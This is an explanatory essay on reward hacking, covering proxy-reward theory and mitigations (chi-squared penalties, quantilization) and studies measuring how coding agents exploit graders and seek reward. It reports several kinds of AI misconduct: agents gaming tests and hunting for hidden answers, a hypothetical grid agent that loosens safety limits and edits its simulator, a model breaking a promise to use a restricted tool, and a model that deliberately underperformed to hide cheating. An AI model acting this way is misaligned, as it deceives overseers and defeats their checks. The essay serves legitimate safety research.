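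Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. A directed search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. Producing the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. But the search could cover only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible texts.

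If the errors had been light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality should not have fallen in the 2022 experiment. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depended on quality. Gao and colleagues suggest a similar cause. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

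Such dependence can cause harm even with normal errors. Suppose half of all responses are good, with a true quality of 1 and an error with standard deviation 1. The other half are bad, with a true quality of 0 and an error with standard deviation 2. The proxy ranks a good response above a bad one 67% of the time, so it looks useful. Among responses scoring above 1, 62% are good. But the share is back to 50% above 2 and falls to about 1 in 4,700 above 6, because the bad responses' scores vary more.

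Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In one of their simulations, the proxy ranked pairs correctly up to 83% of the time and still failed under heavy selection. A company that tests a reward model on ordinary pairs could easily miss the problem.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

If a proxy is reliable only for familiar behaviour, one solution is to stay near that behaviour. *Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and two colleagues, builds on this idea. It defines reward hacking by comparing the result with a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. The definition covers only reasonable proxies, which are those whose correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy.

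In one traffic simulation, a few automated cars help to reduce everyone's travel time. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. But *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that cars trained to maximize average speed may block highway on-ramps. This definition of a reasonable proxy, unlike the strict definition of an unhackable one, lets the proxy and true rewards differ by any amount in situations that almost never occur under the reference policy.

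Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing the usual KL penalty with one that compares how often the new and reference policies reach each situation, as well as which actions they take there, because a small change in action can lead to very different situations. Their penalty also uses the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. If the new policy reaches a situation and takes an action L times as often as the reference policy, the chi-squared divergence is the average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy.

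Chi-squared divergence squares the probability ratio, so it penalizes increases in rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. Raising a behaviour's frequency from once in a billion times to once in a thousand gives a KL divergence of 0.013 but a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000. The larger penalty is appropriate because correlation provides almost no information about behaviour that rare. The behaviour could be 10,000 standard deviations worse than average and still account for only about a tenth of the variance in true reward. *Correlated Proxies* reports that penalizing differences in the situations reached worked better than penalizing differences in actions in all its test environments, which included traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model.

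### Training against the worst plausible reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) turn the same idea into a maxmin problem. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The true reward is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If a new policy gains P on the proxy and its chi-squared divergence is χ², its true gain is at least

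r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

The second term is the largest loss the remainder could cause. This table gives the guarantee for a policy that gains one standard deviation on the proxy.

| Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.8 | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 5 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| 100 | −5.2 | −7.4 |

Both policies in the second row gain the same amount on the proxy, but only the first is guaranteed to improve. A designer who assumes a correlation of 0.8 when it is 0.6 would be wrong to rely on this guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the reference policy never does, because correlation doesn't limit how bad that could be.

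The new method resembles the earlier one but increases the penalty's weight faster as the proxy gets worse. When the correlation drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the weight on the penalty relative to the proxy rises from 0.44 to 0.95 in the earlier method and from 0.48 to 3.2 in the new one.

Liu and colleagues tested two versions, one of which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, in five environments. Both had higher worst-case rewards than the earlier method, which is not very surprising, since they were trained for that. More usefully, their rewards were also higher on average and varied less over a wide range of correlations, so here protecting against the worst case did not reduce performance in more ordinary cases.

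People's real preferences are fixed in advance, and nobody picks the worst reward after seeing the policy. The minimum represents the designer's ignorance of those preferences, and the correlation limits how pessimistic the minimum can be.

### Sampling from the top 1%

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, gives a guarantee without assuming any correlation. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a careful person might take. It ranks them by proxy score and picks one at random from the top 1%, in proportion to its original probability.

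No action becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. If g(x) is the original probability of action x, q(x) is its new probability and c(x) is a cost that is never negative, then

Σ q(x)·c(x) ≤ 100 · Σ g(x)·c(x).

The expected cost is therefore at most 100 times what it was under the trusted distribution. This holds for every cost function, including one an adversary chose after studying the proxy.

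Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. The expected harm from the chosen response cannot exceed the expected total harm from all n responses, so it is at most n times the expected harm from a single response. The next table uses the earlier example of a flaw that affects 1 output in 10,000 and gets the top score. The last column gives the expected true quality without the flaw, assuming quality and error are independent normals with variance 1.

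| Method | Chance of choosing the flaw | Expected quality without the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 0.01% | 0 |
| Best of 100 | 1% | 1.8 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 1% | 1.9 |
| Best of 100,000 | 99.995% | 3.1 |

Choosing from the top 1% gives up a good deal of quality if the proxy has only ordinary errors, but is fairly safe if the proxy has a severe unknown flaw.

The quantilizer's guarantee combines a worst-case bound with a typical-case assumption. The bound covers any cost function, but it is useful only if the trusted distribution has a low expected cost. If that distribution causes a disaster once in a million uses, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% might cause one every 10,000 uses. On a longer task, a quantilizer that chooses each of ten actions separately from the top 1% could make a particular sequence 100^10 times as likely as under the trusted distribution,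 which makes the bound worthless. Choosing among complete plans avoids this, but it requires a trusted distribution over those plans.

### How much a safe reward must specify

All these methods limit how far an optimizer goes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines a very capable agent with no such limit. In its model, a designer gives the agent a proxy for the true reward, which assigns each possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

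They compare the result with two alternatives. The first is the best policy that uses no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over, which is useless but leaves the world much as it was. The second is an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximizes a reward unrelated to what the designer wants, and it may rearrange the world completely.

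Let V be a safety threshold, no higher than the value of the best uninformed policy. Let m and s be the average and standard deviation of the true reward that results from maximizing the best unrelated reward, with m at least 0 and V at least m + s/2. The theorem states that a proxy on which the agent achieves an expected true reward of at least V must contain at least

(1/p) · [V · log₂(V/e) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − e))]

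bits of information about the true reward, where e = m + s/2. The number p measures attainability. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. Then p is the largest of these averages.

The expression in square brackets is roughly the amount of information needed to identify a safe outcome. Dividing by p makes the total much larger, because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable and so must identify many safe ones. If V = 0.5 and e = 0.001, the expression is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy must then contain about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons supply at most about 37 kilobytes. A pretrained language model has learned much more than that about human preferences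 from ordinary text, but nobody has measured how much in bits.

The theorem applies even when the agent is not hostile. One of its examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the safety limits that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The agent isn't trying to cause a blackout, but its changes make a serious one much more likely.

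An agent that maximizes harm would cause a greater loss than one whose reward is unrelated to what we value. Suppose today's world is worth 0.5 and a capable agent could bring about any of 10 million others. Nearly all are worth 0, but each has a one-in-a-million chance of being worth 1 and the same chance of being worth −1. The agent with the unrelated reward will almost certainly produce a world worth 0, destroying everything of value in today's world, for a loss of 0.5. The agent that maximizes harm has a 99.995% chance of finding a world worth −1, for a loss of 1.5.

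### Testing the assumptions

Unlike the theorem on hackable pairs, which concerns a single bad case, this result describes an average over environments and true rewards. It is therefore a kind of typical-case analysis and depends on the assumed prior. The main theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about a nearly identical one. Real reward models, however, are useful because they generalize between similar cases.

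Marklund and colleagues recognize this problem and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same true reward. Here p measures how attainable a whole group is. They argue that p could still be tiny, but their argument assumes that every outcome in a group is equally attainable. A broad group such as "the grid keeps running safely" contains a vast number of outcomes, and a capable agent could nearly always reach at least one. If p is 0.9, the minimum in the numerical example falls from 4 billion bits to between 4 and 5 bits. The strength of the result therefore depends on whether human values divide outcomes into a few broad groups or a huge number of narrow ones.

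Their informal estimate for the coding agent is much larger than half a gigabyte. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of them. For the bracket to reach a terabyte with V = 0.5, e would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Good outcomes could be that rare among all conceivable sequences of data, but the theorem assumes a value for e and doesn't prove it.

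The designer also has to choose the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that continued feedback could reduce this burden, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* provides some evidence. Its method trains a policy on a person's proxy, has people compare the resulting behaviour with that of a reference policy, and learns a correction, mainly for behaviour that the proxy scored too highly. It then repeats the process. On several reward-hacking benchmarks, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the method corrects errors only after they occur, so it helps only if the first serious error is reversible.

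A further assumption is that the agent finds the best policy for its proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that weaker optimization can be safe and useful. Under a mild condition, for any amount of information above zero, optimizing some proxy with some level of pressure produces a policy that beats the best uninformed one. The proof doesn't give a practical way to find that level, and the improvement may be very small.

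Aouad and colleagues use a similar model, which also treats the rewards of different options as independent, but it predicts no catastrophe. They assume that a response nobody has compared with another is, on average, as good as the language model's usual output. Marklund and colleagues assume that an outcome the proxy provides no information about is, on average, far worse than the current state of the world. The first assumption seems reasonable for a chatbot choosing among its own ordinary responses, while the second is more plausible for an agent that can rewrite the safety software of an electricity grid.

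## Coding agents and their tests: how often graders are exploited

A reward model estimates what people would prefer, but companies can grade much programming work more simply, by running the code and seeing whether it works. A coding agent is a language model inside a program. The program sends the model a task, then runs the commands the model outputs and returns the results, until the model outputs no more commands.

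*Coding or Cheating?* (Yuntao Gui, 2026) describes how engineers usually build training tasks for coding agents. They restore a public project to its state just before someone fixed a bug, and give the agent a description of the bug. Hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code determine the reward. Many benchmarks score trained agents the same way.

A model learns little from tasks it always or never solves, because every attempt gets the same reward. If it passes a fraction p of its attempts at a task, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. The most useful training tasks are therefore at the edge of the model's ability, and agents also seem most likely to cheat on these tasks.

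A test suite is a proxy reward, and it can be wrong even when the agent doesn't cheat. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 7.8% of patches count as correct on SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark of real bug fixes, but fail the developers' own test suite.

### What four studies found

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution, but Thaman left some grading material where the agent could access it, as many public benchmarks do. The instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. Thaman measured exploits separately from correctness, since a run could produce a correct result and still include an exploit.

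The rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks with the same opportunities to cheat. A successful honest run typically took 23 tool calls on the harder versions, compared with 12 on the originals. The table shows five of the models, all at least a year old.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
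|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models, although the increase could be due to chance for models with rates near zero. The samples were small enough that a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and their initial training on text. Developers then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%, which suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploitation. But their later training differed in other ways too, so Thaman doesn't treat the comparison as a controlled experiment.

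Thaman also linked the tasks into chains. Exploit rates jumped in chains of five, the shortest to include a step that the agent could not check itself. Simple protections, such as moving grading material out of reach, cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents still completed about 83% of the tasks.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) deliberately made cheating easy in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark first released in November 2025. They used 154 hard programming problems, including nine whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, so an honest solution to those nine often had little chance of passing. The next table counts the problems on which each commercial coding agent clearly cheated.

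| Agent | 145 sound problems | 9 problems with faulty tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 (0.7%) | 4 (44%) |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 (2.1%) | 3 (33%) |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 (0.7%) | 2 (22%) |

Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but the difference between the columns is large for all three. Gabor and colleagues also tested ten models with a common set of tools and found no clear trend in cheating over time. Cheating rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. But newer models solve more of these problems honestly, so they may now cheat on harder tasks instead, which the benchmark doesn't include.

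The other two studies tested models that were current in late 2026. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) set 26 long engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Fourteen models tried each task eight times, for 2,912 trials in total. A separate program, which the agents could not reach, graded the final work on hidden cases. Language models read every trial for signs that the agent had pursued the score without doing the intended work, and people checked each finding that counted.

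They found such attempts in 38 trials, or 1.3%. Only eight of these earned any reward. Setting those eight scores to zero lowered the models' averages by at most 0.13 points out of 100 and did not change their ranking.

Gui studied the hardest conditions, choosing 20 tasks from three large software projects because a model's rewards on them had varied widely between attempts. Eight models attempted each task three times. Gui had removed the answers from the environment and blocked the internet, so the models could not succeed by searching for the answers, but nearly every model tried. At least one model searched on 18 of the 20 tasks, and the other two tasks were among those with the least variable rewards. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, did nothing that Gui considered cheating. For technical reasons, the study did not include OpenAI's models.

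### Why the figures differ

A rate of 1.3% and a finding that nearly every model cheats can both be right. Gui's tables record whether a model tried to cheat in any of its three runs at a task. If every model had a 10% chance of trying on each run, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of the eight models tried on a given task.

The choice of tasks matters even for the same model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was tested in both recent studies, tried to cheat on at least 6 of Gui's 20 tasks, or in at least 10% of its runs. On OWE-Bench its rate was at most 5.3%, the highest rate for any model. Part of this difference may come from Gui's broader definition, which counts an unsuccessful search for the answer. Gui also selected tasks partly to provoke cheating, while Cole and colleagues kept only tasks that had withstood attempts by agents told, during development, to maximize their scores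 without doing the work.

The measured rate of reward hacking can change by a factor of ten depending on how it is defined. On the sound problems in EvilGenie, Claude Code submitted partial solutions 20.7% of the time. These used a structured method that worked for many test cases but did not solve the general problem. Gabor and colleagues classed them as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. Counting them as reward hacking would raise Claude Code's rate from 2.1% to 22.8%, though a programmer who was out of ideas might submit the same code as a best effort.

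An average can also hide that attempts are concentrated in a few problems or one model. In EvilGenie, four of Codex's five cases came from the nine faulty problems, which made up 6% of the total. On OWE-Bench, Gemini 4 Argon made an attempt in 5.3% of its trials, accounting for 11 of the 38 attempts, while the other 13 models averaged 1.0%.

None of these studies measures the total harm done by imperfect tests. On the OWE-Bench tasks where Cole and colleagues could make the comparison, the agents' work scored 18 points higher on the cases the agents could see than on the hidden ones. The agents' own forecasts were too high by 21 points on average. Most of the gap between visible and hidden scores has nothing to do with cheating, which put only 0.13 points at stake. An agent may build something that works on its examples and fails elsewhere. One software attempt in seven passed every visible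 check and then scored zero on the hidden ones.

But that comparison comes from a benchmark whose designers had prevented agents from accessing the grader. Fu and colleagues cite another long-task benchmark, SWE-Marathon, in which agents bypassed the checking program in 10.2% of runs.

### From one trial to many

If each trial has an independent 1.3% chance of containing an attempt, the chance of at least one in 100 trials is 1 − 0.987^100, or about 73%. At that rate, a company that runs thousands of jobs should expect attempts.

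Real attempts cluster by model and by task, so they are not independent. At the OWE-Bench rates, the chance of at least one attempt in 100 trials is over 99% for Gemini 4 Argon and about 63% for a model with the average rate of the other 13. Clustering by task can make the chance much lower. Suppose one task in ten leads to attempts in 13% of trials and the other nine never do. The average rate is still 1.3%, but a company that picks one task at random and runs it 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing an attempt.

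Small rates matter more in training, because a successful attempt can change the model. Eight rewarded attempts in 2,912 trials is about 0.27%, and at that rate a training run of 100,000 trials would reward about 275. Lyu and colleagues trained a small model that learned to exploit its judges after 234 to 804 rewarded responses. The comparison is loose, since a coding agent's 275 successes might use many different methods and earn little reward. But it suggests that a flaw too rare to affect a benchmark could still affect what a model learns.

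### Acting on beliefs about the grader

These rates don't measure why agents exploited their graders. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can cheat out of narrow habit, without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

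When the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way. To tell them apart, researchers have to make the model believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants. Describing the grader's preferences in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may disbelieve the description or suspect a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

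Højmark and colleagues instead trained the model on synthetic documents, such as made-up news articles and academic papers, that treat the belief as fact. They made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers some feature of code, such as a particular way of writing loops, while the developer prefers the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. The prompts in the later tests did not include these preferences.

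Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, define the grader gap for a feature f as

rate of f when the grader wants f and the developer doesn't − rate of f when the developer wants f and the grader doesn't.

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader and −100 for one that always follows the developer. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero, even if it has a strong habit of its own, because the habit appears in both copies and cancels out. The second copy also helps rule out the possibility that the documents merely drew attention to the feature.

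The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader on coding style, averaged over 14 tests, whether the grader conflicted with the user, the developer or a fictional EU regulation. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the degree to which the models favored one over the other changed much less. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not to authorities in general.

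Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete the task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded completing the task and a developer that wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and a developer that wanted the task completed.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
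|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion did not make it more dishonest. The other copy became much more honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting point, perhaps because they made promises and honesty more prominent.

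### Checking the measurement

Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose tendencies they knew, since nobody knows what o3 aims at. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one the developer. On short programming tasks, the largest gap for each copy favoured the party it had learned to please.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had independently trained to hack rewards. The gpt-oss-120b version had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Redwood's version of Kimi K2.5, another open model, changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to hack less thoroughly.

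The ordinary gpt-oss-120b has a gap of 33 points, so it shows some reward-seeking by this measure. But the result shows that training a model to cheat on tests can make it more sensitive to graders' preferences about style, where there is nothing to cheat at.

The o3 results come from one training run, and the trend appeared in only some of the tests, with varying strength. Because the tested versions had no safety training, the results don't show how the released o3 would behave. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as dependent on the situation, so a model might think about graders in coding tasks but not in conversation.

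In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the details or the amount of training, but one positive and one negative result are not enough to tell which matters.

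### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A training process can spread a trait that it never rewards directly. Suppose one round of training multiplies the probability of each response by some factor w, which averages 1 over all responses. If z measures how strongly a response shows a trait, then

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with more of the trait also tend to have larger factors. This is a simple form of the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution. For example, if 10% of responses have a trait and training multiplies their probability by 1.09 and that of the rest by 0.99, the share rises to 10.9%. The trait need not be what earned the reward.

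*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial model. The reward depended only on the quality of each action, and the researchers varied the correlation between quality and an unrelated trait. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, although the reward was the same in every case.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as finding out what the grader rewards. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough variety in training can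 make reward-seeking dominant however rare it is at the start.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose 98.9% of a model's attempts are honest, 1% use a trick that works in only one environment, and 0.1% begin by working out what the grader rewards. Each training step in an environment multiplies the odds of that environment's trick relative to honest work by 1.02. Each step in any environment multiplies the odds of the grader-focused approach by 1.005.

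If all 2,000 training steps take place in one environment, almost all attempts end up using the trick. But if the steps are divided equally among 100 environments, each environment's trick is reinforced for only 20 steps, and its odds grow by a factor of about 1.5. The grader-focused approach is reinforced in all 2,000 steps, so its odds grow by a factor of more than 21,000 and it ends up in over 95% of attempts.

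The calculation assumes that thinking about the grader earns slightly more reward than honest work everywhere. That won't be true if most graders reward only sound work. By the same calculation, training also favours useful general habits, such as testing one's own code. Variety makes general strategies more likely, but it doesn't by itself make training dangerous, because which strategies succeed depends on what the graders reward.

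### Signs in recent models

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on how the company tested the model. According to the card, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. According to the card for Claude Fable 5, that model increasingly attends to whether it could earn reward through a flaw in its environment, and this can affect its behaviour. A model that is aware of a grader isn't necessarily seeking reward, since it might ignore the grader's preferences.

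Some models also write openly about their graders. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 did so in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy the grader in 39–42%, so some of these actions came without any written mention of the grader. Thaman similarly found that models that showed their reasoning gave an explicit rationale in 72% of their exploits, usually that the exploit was a sensible way to save time. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have missed the other 28%.

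### A habit or an aim

Gui interprets the attempts as a "learned shortcut" that models acquired in training environments where the answer was available. Most of the measured rates fit this interpretation. Gui's models usually started looking for the answer after honest work had stalled. Harder tasks raised exploit rates for all of Thaman's models, and EvilGenie's agents cheated most where honest work was least likely to pass. If this is the whole explanation, developers can prevent many exploits through ordinary engineering, by removing leaked answers from training tasks and keeping models from accessing graders.

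Gui's models kept searching for answers in an environment that contained none. This could be explained by habit, or by a general tendency to seek reward if the models didn't know there were no answers to find. Thaman's comparison of the two DeepSeek models is also consistent with either explanation, because reinforcement learning could teach specific tricks or a general tendency to seek reward.

The o3 results are harder to explain as shortcuts, because a habit tied to particular tasks should not change when documents reverse a fictional grader's preference about loops. At least one training run seems to have produced a more general tendency, which could apply to whatever grader the model believed in. This is good evidence about one model before safety training, but it doesn't show that the tendency caused the 38 attempts on OWE-Bench, which may well have been shortcuts.

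Adversarial analysis would be more useful if a model sought reward, because the model might look for flaws in graders it had never encountered. Fixing known flaws would then protect developers less. Retraining might not help much either, since it could teach the model which behaviour a particular grader punishes without making it less inclined to seek reward. Critics of the security argument would still be right that the training process is not an adversary, but developers would also have to consider what flaws the trained model might search for.

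Even so, such a model is a self-interested optimizer. When the late version of o3 believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time. This benefited the developer, so an adversary would have had no reason to do it. But the method cannot distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The second kind could stop cooperating once the grader no longer had power over it.

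Højmark and colleagues cite one case in which a model acted more like an adversary. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, a model that had obtained the correct answers without permission deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". One case doesn't show how often this happens. But hiding cheating lowers the measured rate of cheating, so low rates become weaker evidence of good behaviour as models get better at recognizing when someone is checking.
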